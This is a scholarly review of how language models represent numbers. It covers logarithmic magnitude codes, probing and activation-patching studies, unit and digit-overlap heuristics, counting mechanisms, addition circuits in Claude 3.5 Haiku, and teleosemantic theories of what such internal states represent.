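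The units complicate this conclusion. Cacioli found that the models' states were less similar for equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, than for different amounts in the same unit. The models may therefore have failed because they did not convert units, rather than because they could not compare magnitudes. Cacioli had registered a plan to repeat the test with a single unit in this case, but did not do so. The units could also explain part of the geometry, because the lengths of time named by "second", "minute", "hour", "day" and "year" grow by large factors. A model that merely arranged these words in order would produce distances that look somewhat logarithmic.

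*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of units by asking seven models from the Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 families to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart and did much worse when they were close. Models of this size can therefore compare quantities across units, so Cacioli's chance-level scores may be partly due to the prompts or the particular models.

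The errors were also related to which numeral and which unit was larger. These cues can conflict: in 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger numeral belongs to the smaller length. For nearly equal lengths, Sasaki and colleagues found that these two cues alone explained 76% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred each answer, while the true ratio between the lengths explained 2%. When they changed the activations along directions for the two cues, the answers shifted accordingly.

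A plot of accuracy against ratio would rise as the quantities move apart, as it does for an observer who obeys Weber's law. The models can produce that curve without putting both quantities on a common scale, because the cues tend to agree when the quantities are far apart. Ratio-dependent answers are therefore weaker evidence for an analog code. The same problem may affect Cacioli's "three dozen", where a model has to combine "three" with a word for a unit of twelve.

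### Changing the activations

Zhu and colleagues tested whether models use the direction their probe had found by adding a vector along it while Mistral 7B solved four-digit additions. When they changed layers 14 to 19, the model gave a larger sum than before in 73% of problems. But they counted any increase as a success, however large. In one example, the model's answer to 2,936 + 3,519 went from 6,455 to 12,515. This is good evidence that the direction affects the size of the answer, but not that the model uses it to calculate an exact sum.

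Another of their experiments suggests that it does not. While Mistral added 5,678 and 1,234, they replaced the state at a single digit with the state at the same place in 9,999. A probe on such a state can read the number formed by the digits up to that point, so the state at the third digit carries information about 999 and not just 9. But when they replaced the state at the 7, the model answered 6,932, which is 5,698 + 1,234, so it had used only the 9 from the new state.

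Cacioli's intervention used the comparisons with expressions like "three dozen". Moving Llama's states along the magnitude direction in layer 5 changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of moving them in random directions. In layer 13 of Mistral the change was 1.1 points, almost three times the effect of random directions. In both models, larger changes to the states had larger effects. In layer 23 of Llama, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest, moving the states along the magnitude direction had barely more effect than moving them in a random one. Cacioli concludes that the models compare magnitudes in different layers from those with the clearest geometry.

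The effects are small, and the paper reports the one in layer 23 inconsistently, as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 points in the discussion. The direction is also uncertain. Cacioli's probe fitted perfectly in every layer, but it had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, and a probe with that many weights can match almost any 26 values exactly, including random ones. Cacioli found some support for the direction by checking that the one in which the states varied most also correlated with the logarithm of the number. But many other sets of weights would have fitted equally well, and some might have had a larger effect on the answers.

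A weak effect in a late layer also doesn't show that the model never used the geometry. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing the states at the numerals changed a sum only in the earlier layers. After about layer 20, the sum depended instead on the state at the last token, where the model stores its result. A change to the numerals in layer 23 could therefore come after the model had passed on the information. Moving the states along several directions at both positions would help separate these possibilities.

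### How often numbers occur in text

Nobody designs these models to have logarithmic spacing, so it must come from training. Cacioli's explanation is efficient coding, a theory that neuroscientists also use to explain logarithmic coding in brains. According to this theory, a system that can distinguish only a limited number of values should devote more of its range to the values that occur most often. In the simplest version, a number's position on the scale is the share of all occurrences that belong to smaller numbers, so common numbers are spaced further apart than rare ones. If each number *n* occurred in proportion to 1/*n*, the result would be a logarithmic code, in which the numbers from 10 to 20 take up about the same length of the scale as those from 100 to 200 because they make up about the same share of occurrences.

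Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers up to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^0.77, so large numbers were somewhat more common than under the 1/*n* pattern that would predict logarithmic spacing. On the simplest version of the theory, position would then grow as *n*^0.23, and the distance from 100 to 200 would be about 1.7 times the distance from 10 to 20. The two distances would be equal on a logarithmic scale, while the first would be ten times the second on a linear scale. The predicted spacing is therefore much closer to logarithmic than to linear, but the models compress numbers even more, with an exponent of about 0.01.

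Cacioli suggests that the models compress so strongly because they have to fit numbers into the same space as everything else they represent, or because they lack the physical limits of a brain. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the theory, which says that systems compress because their capacity is limited. Another planned test examined whether precision falls as numbers get larger, and it gave the predicted result in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen.

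Cacioli acknowledges that all of this is a correlation between texts and models. To find out what causes the geometry, researchers have to change the texts. Fu and colleagues did this for the wave pattern. They trained small transformers on ten billion tokens of text after replacing every number with one drawn at random, so that each number was as common as before but no longer appeared in sensible contexts. The waves still appeared, but probes could no longer recover a number's last digit or whether it was even, as they could with the original text. Frequency was therefore enough to produce the waves, while the structure that probes could use depended on the words and other numbers nearby.

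They did not measure logarithmic spacing, but the same method could test Cacioli's explanation. If the spacing still appeared when the numbers were random, frequency would be enough to produce it. If it disappeared, the explanation would have to involve the contexts in which numbers appear.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give an account of this kind for dates and places. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that such a symmetry makes simple models of word meaning arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth line. They find the same shapes in large language models. The circle persists even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months, because other words also carry information about the time of year.

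A similar account might work for magnitudes. If how often two numbers occur together depended on their ratio, then 10 and 20 would be related in text the way 100 and 200 are, and pairs with equal ratios would tend to be equally far apart in the model's representations. This extrapolates from Karkada and colleagues' result, and testing it would require counts of which numbers occur together. It has the advantage of explaining why equally common nouns do not form a line.

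### The same numbers in different tasks

A magnitude direction would be of limited use if it appeared only in sentences like "The number 20 is a quantity". In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared models' internal states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order, and whether a number is odd or prime. They used four models, including the older BERT and GPT-2 and a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on mathematics.

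In most tasks, numbers closer together had more similar states, and similarity also depended on the ratio between them. The arrangements matched well across tasks once Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled them. The remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. But the states for different tasks mostly occupied different directions in activation space, so a magnitude probe trained on sentences about apples might fail on sentences about multiplication.

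Hu and colleagues also found that in the mathematical model the direction separating odd numbers from even ones was almost at a right angle to the magnitude direction (88.8 degrees), while the direction separating primes from composites was at 68.8 degrees. They infer that the model keeps parity independent of magnitude. The angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the odd numbers from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average 5, so any effect of magnitude on the difference between the groups tends to cancel out. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so some tilt toward the magnitude direction is expected. A larger range of numbers would better test how parity and primality relate to magnitude in the model.

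### Whether models encode magnitude explicitly

Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, say instead that transformers do not encode magnitude explicitly. A model learns each number's embedding from the contexts in which the number appears, and they argue that many numbers appear too rarely for the model to learn how, for example, 153 differs from 154. They therefore add a token before every numeral and compute that token's embedding from the number's value. Models with this token did better at arithmetic than the ordinary transformers used for comparison.

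The improvement shows that information about value is useful to a model, but not that ordinary models lack it. Dutulescu and colleagues make their claim to motivate the new token and do not support it with probes. Kadlčík and colleagues' results count against the strong version, because their probe identified numbers it had not seen in training, which would be impossible if the embeddings of different numbers were unrelated. The weaker claim is correct, because nothing in the standard design computes a state from a number's value, so any magnitude code has to emerge from training.

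A model with such a code may still fail to use it. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A single probe could recover the logarithm of the number from both notations, with a typical error of 2.3% in their best example. On real scientific papers, the error rose to 19%. Another probe identified the larger number more than 90% of the time in every model. But when the models themselves answered after seeing one example, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and two of them almost always chose the second number. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, though nobody outside the company can probe its activations.

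Despite this gap, the magnitude code may still matter to the answers. Models whose first three layers gave better probe results also tended to answer better, although probes in those layers were less accurate than probes in later ones. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that information in the late layers arrives too late to help, which fits Cacioli's finding that interventions worked best in early layers. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the task, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. It reached 95% when they also rewarded states from which a probe could read the comparison, although one of the seven models did slightly worse. Better number codes and better answers can therefore develop together, but they did not change a trained model's states while it answered, so their results do not show which states the model relies on.

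## Numerals, collections and units: whether the arguments apply to language models

The infants in Xu and Spelke's experiment saw cards with eight or sixteen dots and no numeral, so they could misjudge how many dots there were. A language model that reads "16" has nothing to estimate, because its input already names the number. A magnitude code in the model can only place that number among others, for example by putting 16 halfway between 8 and 32 on a logarithmic scale.

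A closer human parallel is an adult who reads numerals. As Cacioli notes, Moyer and Landauer found in 1967 that people decide faster which of two digits is larger when the digits are further apart in value. Hu and colleagues connect such effects with Dehaene's triple-code model, in which people represent numbers as digits, words and analog magnitudes, and translate between these codes as a task requires. But adults have also seen collections, while a language model that takes only text can connect its code with collections only through descriptions of them or through items in the text itself.

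Models that also take images are an intermediate case between infants and text-only models. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* divides visual counting into three stages: picking out the objects, representing how many there are, and turning the result into a symbol. An infant has only the first two stages, while a text model that reads "16" starts with the symbol. In tests with artificial Go boards, probes could still recover quantity from the visual component well beyond the range of the training examples, where the models' answers failed.

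### Shared digits in place of shared area

Area and density cannot explain how a model responds to numerals, but numerals have other confounds. Small numbers are more common in text, large numbers have longer numerals, and two numerals can share digits even when their values are far apart. Cacioli's controls cover frequency and length, but not how many digits two numerals share.

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measured how shared digits affect the similarity that language models see between numbers. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model rated every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, giving a million ratings per model.

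They then predicted the ratings from two distances. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The second distance, which they call log-linear, is 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|). For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The numerals 331 and 231 have an edit distance of 1 and a log-linear distance of 0.30. For 331 and 357, the distances are 2 and 0.07.

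In some prompts, Marjieh and colleagues marked the numbers as integers, by writing "int(331)", or as strings of characters, by writing "str(331)". Averaged over the six models, the distances accounted for these shares of the variation in the ratings:

| Prompt | Ratio distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numerals | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Marked as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
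| Marked as strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

In all three cases, ratio distance predicts the ratings better than edit distance, which measures difference in spelling. Adding edit distance to ratio distance still improves the prediction by about 12 percentage points for plain numerals, and by 8 when the prompt marks them as integers. Ordinary differences between the numbers predict the ratings less well than ratios do.

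However, the question "How similar are the two numbers?" is ambiguous, and a person might reasonably answer that 331 and 231 are similar because they share two digits. Another of their experiments removed this ambiguity. The models had to choose the test tube with the concentration most similar to a target of about 785 parts per million. One tube held 685 parts per million and the other 791. The second is closer in value, but the numeral for the first is closer in edit distance. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 37% of such cases with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers, compared with 11% and 19% for the 70B version and 0.02% and 0.41% for GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024, and the large differences between them suggest that better training can nearly remove the bias from this kind of decision.

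The bias also appears inside Llama 3.1 8B. Marjieh and colleagues trained one probe to recover the ratio distance between two numbers from the model's activations, and another to recover the edit distance. The first probe's output correlated at 0.92 with ratio distance, but also at 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap is inevitable, because numbers close in value often share their first digits. But Marjieh and colleagues also found that the first probe's output contained traces of the pattern that edit distance produces.

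Shared digits have a larger effect on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that the overlap between two numerals' strings predicted the similarity of their embeddings better than their distance in value did, in tests that included decimals. Google's recent embeddinggemma-300m showed one of the strongest correlations with string overlap and one of the weakest with numerical distance.

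### Whether the depth analogy helps

Clarke and Beck compare the ANS to depth perception to show that a system can represent number even if it calculates number from other quantities. The same reply works for some properties of numerals. A three-digit numeral that starts with 7 stands for a number from 700 to 799. A model that estimated a number's size from the numeral's length and first digit would be using good evidence, just as vision does when it estimates depth from the differences between the two eyes' images.

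Edit distance is different because it ignores which digit changes. Replacing one digit can turn 785 into 786 or 185. So an edit distance of 1 is poor evidence that two numbers are close, and a model that relies on it in the test-tube task makes a mistake about concentration. This mistake does not show that the model fails to represent number, just as a bias from dot size does not show that people fail to. But it does mean that we cannot use the depth analogy to defend the string effect as a sensible use of evidence.

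In the dot experiments, the best evidence of sensitivity to number came from comparisons between things that had little in common except number, such as tones and dots. The closest equivalent in text is to compare numbers written in different notations. Yuchi and colleagues reported that a single probe worked for both ordinary and scientific notation. This is good evidence for a component that tracks a number's value rather than its spelling, although their probes were much less accurate on numbers from real scientific papers.

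With text, an experimenter can also change the number without changing the numeral, an experiment that is impossible with dots. The numeral "110" stands for 110 in base ten, 72 in base eight and 20 in base four, so the experimenter only has to change what the prompt says about the base.

Marjieh and colleagues tested three models with numbers in bases four and eight, though for a different purpose. In base four, edit distance predicted the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B better than ratio did, whereas in base ten ratio was the better predictor. For the Llama model, the share that ratio explained on its own fell from 78% to 34%. This suggests that the model's sensitivity to value depends on familiar notation. A more direct test would keep "110" in the prompt, change the base from ten to four, and check whether the numeral's position along a magnitude direction moves from near 100 to near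 20.

### Three pairs of shoes

Even a code that tracks numerical value perfectly might never be used to attribute a number to a collection under a sortal, as people do when they count Frege's deck as 52 cards. The model's state at "20" in "The number 20 is a quantity" is not about any collection, and a probe that decodes 20 from that state might also decode 20 from "the number 20 bus", where the numeral is a label.

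The phrase "three pairs of shoes" can test whether a magnitude direction represents the number of a collection under a sortal, because the same collection is three pairs but six shoes. At the word "three", the direction should give a value near 3 because of the word itself. A more informative measurement comes after the model has read a question about shoes or about pairs but before it answers. If the direction does represent number under a sortal, the value should then be near 6 for the question about shoes and near 3 for the question about pairs. "Three pairs of scissors" would be a useful control, because it begins with the same three words but describes only three scissors.

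A correct answer would not be enough, since a model could multiply three by two. A state near 6 might then be the result of that calculation, with no more connection to shoes than the answer to "3 × 2". Researchers would also need a causal intervention. If they moved the state from 6 to 8, the model should answer that there are eight shoes and conclude, for example, that there are four pairs. This test is an inference from the argument about second-order character, and none of the studies described here runs it.

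The case for attributing number to a collection would be stronger if the text contained items to count but no numeral for the total.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed example is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. In one case, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. The input does not include these quantities, because each token reaches the model as a vocabulary index, without its length.

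A linear probe could predict the character count very accurately from an early layer. But the average states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a curve can keep 150 counts distinguishable in a small space, whereas a straight line would have to be extremely long. The code is therefore more than a magnitude direction, even though a probe can find one in it.

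Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, patterns of activation that each respond to a range of counts. The features for larger counts respond over wider ranges, which they compare to how brains represent number. It is less clear that this widening follows Weber's law. One feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55, a range of 20 centred on 45. If width grew in proportion to the count, a feature centred on 100 should have a range of about 44. They describe the widening as slow and do not report a test of proportionality.

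The model uses this code. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the six dimensions made its predictions worse mainly where the next token was a line break.

Several of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, estimate how many tokens have appeared since the last line break. In effect, they multiply this number by the average token length, about four characters, and correct the result for longer or shorter tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. This process, which does not go through the characters one by one, resembles the indirect models of the ANS.

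So it is unclear whether the model represents the number of characters or the length of the line. In a fixed-width font, a line's length depends only on how many characters it has, but in a proportional font it also depends on which characters they are, since "mmm" takes up more space than "iii". Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model might infer such a font and use width in pixels. A study of text wrapped by width could show which quantity the model's code tracks. If the code tracked the number of characters even where width better predicted line breaks, calling it a representation of number would be much more plausible.

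The evidence on sortals is also mixed. The same line may be eight words or 42 characters, depending on the sortal. Haiku tracks the characters in a line and has other features for the row and column of a table, so it can track several kinds of unit. But Gurnee and colleagues describe separate families of features, not one mechanism that counts whatever a sortal picks out.

The researchers also created an illusion. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark a sensible place to start measuring a line. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary text, some attention heads responded to it as they normally would to a line break, and the model became less likely to start a new line. Of the 180 character pairs they tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were generally ones used in code. Like the lines in the dumbbell experiments, "@@" distorts an estimate by changing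 how the system divides its input, though it changes where the collection begins rather than what counts as one item.

### Items in a list

Lists are closer to dots because each word is a separate item. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, gave models lists such as "apple, apple, apple" or "apple, banana, orange". They then copied the model's internal state at one item into a short prompt containing a placeholder and a question about how many there were. If the state carried a count, the model should answer with that count.

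For lists that repeated one fruit, this worked almost perfectly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The state at the fifth apple produced the answer 5, and the state at the ninth produced 9 with a probability of 0.84. For lists of different fruits, the probability of the right number was 0.57 at the fifth item and 0.07 at the seventh. The code therefore seems much clearer when the items are identical than when they only fall under a more general sortal such as "fruit". The method may exaggerate the difference, though, because the question in the short prompt is about a single kind of item.

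Hasani and colleagues also copied states from the end of one list into the beginning of another. The next item in the second list then carried a count one higher than the total of the first list, whatever its real position. This is good evidence that the model keeps a running count. However, the models also relied on separators such as commas. A list of nine items normally has eight commas, so a state that tracked commas or position would usually give the right total.

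Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, tested five small models on lists that distinguish counting items from counting positions. When a list without commas had nine apples with one banana in the middle, none of the models answered that "apple" appeared nine times. Qwen 2.5 3B answered 10, the total number of words. It had given the right answer for ten apples, so it could count the list but did not restrict the count to apples.

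Venkatesh also found that a probe could recover the number of repeated words almost perfectly in models that gave the wrong answer, and concluded that a later part of the network overwrites a correct count. Changing that part did change the answer. But each added word also made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have detected the length of the prompt instead. Experiments with dots have the same problem when total area increases with the number of dots.

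Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, largely avoid this problem by scattering a few records through a long passage of unrelated text. Each record names a city and gives it a score, and the model has to give the number of records. Models did badly when they had to answer at once. In 1,000-token passages, median accuracy across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Models did much better when they could write out their reasoning first, usually by listing the records.

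Among published tests, another version of the task comes closest to the shoes test. Each passage contained ten records, some about cities and the rest about flowers, and the model had to count only one kind. If three records were about cities, the correct answer was three or seven, depending on the sortal in the question. With written reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right 96% of the time and Gemma-4-E4B 62%. Without it, each was right less than a third of the time.

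These models can clearly count under a sortal when they can make a list. But counting cities and not flowers is like counting only the blue dots. It does not require a change of unit, as switching from counting pairs to counting shoes does. Shan and colleagues also did not test whether the same internal state takes the value 3 for cities and 7 for flowers.

They did investigate the states that guide the listing in the original task. When they copied the state at a later record in the model's list to the position of the previous record, the model usually skipped ahead and continued from the later one. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials, and in none when they put the original state back. They acknowledge that the copied states contain the content of the record as well as the count. The model might therefore have continued from a particular city without using its number in the list. The final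 total depended on the list the model had written. Erasing the states for that list reduced Qwen's accuracy from 97% to 1%, while erasing those for the original records had no effect.

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* gives another reason to doubt that language models have one general counter. Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols in longer and longer sequences. The models were very accurate up to a limit, and then their answers were suddenly far off, often round numbers such as 500. An observer who followed Weber's law would lose precision gradually. In several models, the limit also shifted when Dai and Fan changed the symbol or the punctuation between symbols. A counter that responded only to the number of items should have the same limit whether the items were letters or Chinese characters.

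These studies show that some of a model's internal states track how many items it has read or listed. Tests that use numerals in sentences like "The number 20 is a quantity" cannot show this. However, the studies do not show that the magnitude direction for numerals also encodes these counts. Researchers could test this by training a probe on numerals and applying it to the model's internal state at the seventh apple in a list.

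### Number, duration and distance

Burge's proposal that the ANS represents pure magnitudes would gain support if the same state represented the size of a collection on one occasion and a duration or length on another. Cacioli found logarithmic spacing for numbers, durations and distances in language models, but this shows only that the three have a similar format. The same model could still represent each along a different direction.

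Cacioli had planned to compare Weber fractions across the three domains, but could not estimate them for durations and distances, where the models did no better than chance. Equal Weber fractions would have been weak evidence anyway, since the elephants' judgments by smell also depended on ratio.

A better test would train a probe on one domain and apply it to another, but numerals make the results of such a test easy to misinterpret. "20 apples", "20 seconds" and "20 metres" all contain "20", so a probe that gave 20 for each phrase might only be detecting the numeral. The test needs expressions in which the numeral alone doesn't determine the magnitude. For example, a probe for duration should give the same value for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", although the numerals differ by a factor of 60. The low similarity that Cacioli found between the states for such pairs counts against a common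 scale.

Sasaki and colleagues tested the common scale more directly. A model can compare 110 cm with 1.2 m by combining the difference between the numerals with the difference between the units. In base-ten logarithms, 110 is larger than 1.2 by 1.96 and a metre is larger than a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is longer by 0.04. The model could instead convert both lengths to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. Only the second method requires a state that represents each length independently of its unit.

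When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the correct difference between the lengths accounted for 69% of the variation in how strongly it preferred one answer. Two simpler cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, together accounted for 82%. The 69% does not show that the model used a common scale, because the simpler cues usually favor the correct answer too, unless the lengths are nearly equal.

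Sasaki and colleagues then changed the model's activations. They identified one part that corresponded to the difference between numerals and another that corresponded to the difference between units. They took the numeral part from one comparison and the unit part from another, put both into a third, and checked whether the answer matched the combination. In every layer they reported, this controlled the answers better than replacing the parts that corresponded to the two lengths on a common scale. Replacing the common-scale parts still worked more often than chance, so the model may represent lengths on a common scale to some extent.

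The same pattern appeared for masses. Sasaki and colleagues did not test whether the parts they found for lengths also work for masses. But if a model mostly compares lengths without a common scale for centimetres and metres, there is little reason to expect a scale that also covers seconds or apples. The model's separate cues fit better with a content made up of a number and a unit than with a pure magnitude, which has no unit.

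Models can apparently arrange the same numerals differently depending on what the numerals stand for, which is another reason to doubt that they use one scale for all quantities. *The Other Mind* (2025) collected twelve models' ratings of the similarity between pairs of years and between pairs of plain numbers. Logarithmic distance best predicted the ratings of plain numbers in most models. For years, the best predictor in most models also included a reference year, which was 2024 for GPT-4o and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models rated years far from the reference as more similar to each other. The ratings therefore compress both numbers and years, but they compress years around a point near the present.

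### 3.5 and √2 in the input

Clarke and Beck limit the ANS to rational numbers because of how it computes its values. That reason does not apply to language models, which can receive "3.5" or "√2" as input without having to compute the value.

Yuchi and colleagues' probe estimated the size of decimals, so the magnitude component they found is not limited to whole numbers. But the probe's typical error was 2.3% even in their best example, and √2 differs from 1.4 by only about 1%. A probe might place "√2" in the right region but fail to distinguish it from "1.4". The rest of the activation vector would still differ between the two, because the input symbols differ.

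Finding different states for √2 and 1.4 would therefore prove little, since a system that treated both as meaningless strings would also have different states for them. The magnitude component is too imprecise to pick out √2 exactly. If anything in the model refers to √2, it must do so through how the model uses the symbol, for example by answering that its square is exactly 2.

Whether a numeral stands for a rational number also depends on how it is used. As a decimal, 3.10 is smaller than 3.9, but version 3.10 of a program normally comes after version 3.9. A state that placed "3.10" below "3.9" would be correct for decimals but wrong for versions, so the numeral alone doesn't determine what the state should represent.

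## Exactness, use and borrowed reference: what could fix the content

Arithmetic is well suited to studying how a model uses numerals, because each problem has one exact answer and researchers can trace how the model reaches it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model that tracks the length of a line.

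### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximately reproduces Haiku's activations with 30 million features. These are easier to interpret than Haiku's own neurons, many of which do several unrelated things. They then traced how the features influence one another when the model completes "36+59=" and found two parallel paths.

One path works with rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 activates a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 activates a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

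The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku also uses it outside arithmetic problems. For example, it is active in a table of astronomical measurements when Haiku predicts that a measurement that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45, the earlier ones having lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active when Haiku predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9.

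When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They chose examples that worked, and say that their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they try. However, they made the swap in Haiku itself, so the evidence that the last-digit path affects its answers does not depend only on the replacement model.

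Other models seem to add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by combining the helices for two numbers into the helix for the sum. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that adds 6 and 8 on several circles at once. On a circle with five positions, 6 is at position 1 and 8 is at position 3, so the sum is at position 4. On a circle with ten positions, the sum is also at position 4.

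These circles cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so a model that adds in this way also needs a longer circle or some other code for size. The forum version of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* similarly proposes an additional structure for magnitude, because repeating features alone do not easily explain how a model can tell which of two numbers is greater. A rough code for size may therefore be a common part of exact arithmetic in these models.

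The code for size must still be fairly precise, because even when the last digit is right, the rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum to give the right answer. A rough code with the average adult's Weber fraction of 0.11, and noise like that in the linear model of the ANS, would be close enough more than 99% of the time for a sum of 15, but only about 37% of the time for a sum of 95. To reach 99% for a sum of 95, the Weber fraction would have to be about 0.02. Haiku can do better than the ANS because it starts from exact numerals, and its rough path need not be noisy in the way the ANS is.

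### Whether both paths represent 95

The states in the two paths have different contents, and neither picks out 95 alone. A state that represents the sum as 95 should be wrong when the sum is something else. But the state for a sum ending in 5 is also correct for 26 + 39, which is 65, and the state for a sum near 92 is also correct for 36 + 57, which is 93. So the two paths do not represent 95 in different ways, though Clarke and Beck's distinction between reference and mode of presentation suggests that they might.

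They are more like the two hands of a clock. An hour hand slightly past the three shows roughly what time it is. A minute hand at quarter past is correct at 3:15, but also at 4:15. Both hands concern the present time, but neither specifies 3:15 alone. Similarly, both of Haiku's states concern the sum of 36 and 59, and it takes both to specify 95. In a helix, a single vector could carry both kinds of information, because a point on a helix has a position along the axis and an angle around it.

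If the argument from imprecision is right, the rough path does not represent number, because it does not reliably distinguish 94 from 95. Yet the model combines the rough path's result with the information that the sum ends in 5, and only a number written in digits has a last digit. A state about something other than number could help the model choose between 85 and 95 only if a further step translated it into information about number. The state near 92 seems to need no translation. It narrows down which exact number is the answer, although it is not exact.

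This is a counterexample to the claim that imprecise states cannot represent numbers. It does less to show that the ANS represents number, because an infant or a pigeon has no second path that supplies a last digit. Someone who accepts the argument from imprecision could instead hold that a rough state represents number only in a system that also has exact representations of number. An infant's ANS would then not represent number, but an adult's might, for example if adults use it to notice that 36 and 59 cannot add up to 905. That would be strange, since the adult's ANS could work exactly as it did before the adult learned to count.

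### Two theories of content

A naturalistic theory of content would explain what a state represents in terms of causes, functions and history, without assuming that anything already has a meaning. Clarke and Beck have no such theory to show that the ANS represents number rather than numerosity. They mention Karen Neander's and Nicholas Shea's theories but say that neither works at the right level of detail.

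Both theories tie content to function, an approach known as teleosemantics. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) credits Ruth Millikan with developing it and Neander and David Papineau with elaborating it. Neander's version holds, roughly, that a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The system has this function if evolution preserved the system because it responded this way.

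Shea's theory gives more weight to what a system does with its states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) explains the theory and applies it to language models. On this theory, an internal state or structure gets content from correlating with something in the world, or from sharing its structure, if exploiting that relation explains the system's success at some task. A task is defined by the outcomes that evolution, the system's own survival or learning from feedback has reinforced.

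The theories can assign different contents to the same state. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, Neander holds that its visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because this is what the frog's visual system responds to. On Shea's theory, the state represents a fly or something nutritious, since frogs kept the habit of snapping at small dark things only because those things were usually food.

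Neither theory seems able to distinguish number from numerosity if a collection's numerosity is just the size that corresponds to its number. Whenever responding to one helped an animal, responding to the other did too. But both theories could distinguish number from area, because the two often vary separately in nature as well as in experiments. Shea's theory may even count against number as the content in some cases. An animal that chooses the bush with more berries benefits from the amount of food, so amount of food might explain its success better than number. Number better explains the success of an animal that avoids a larger group of rivals.

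### What a magnitude direction is for

On Neander's theory, the magnitude direction that Cacioli found in Llama 3 8B seems to represent numerals, since numerals are what the model receives and responds to. However, Neander designed the theory for perception, and applying it to a text model is a stretch. On Shea's theory, the direction could instead represent numbers, but only if two conditions hold.

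Williams calls the first condition causal sensitivity, meaning that the rest of the system must respond to the internal structure. In an example Williams takes from Shea, neurons differ slightly in colour, and these differences happen to match some relation between things in the environment. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain depends on them. Cacioli intervened on the direction and found that it had some causal influence in an early layer of Llama, but very little in the later layer where the logarithmic geometry is clearest.

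The second condition is that the match between the internal structure and the world must help explain the system's success. What counts as success depends on the model's training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained only to predict text still succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", but a model also trained on feedback from people who prefer true answers fails if it does so.

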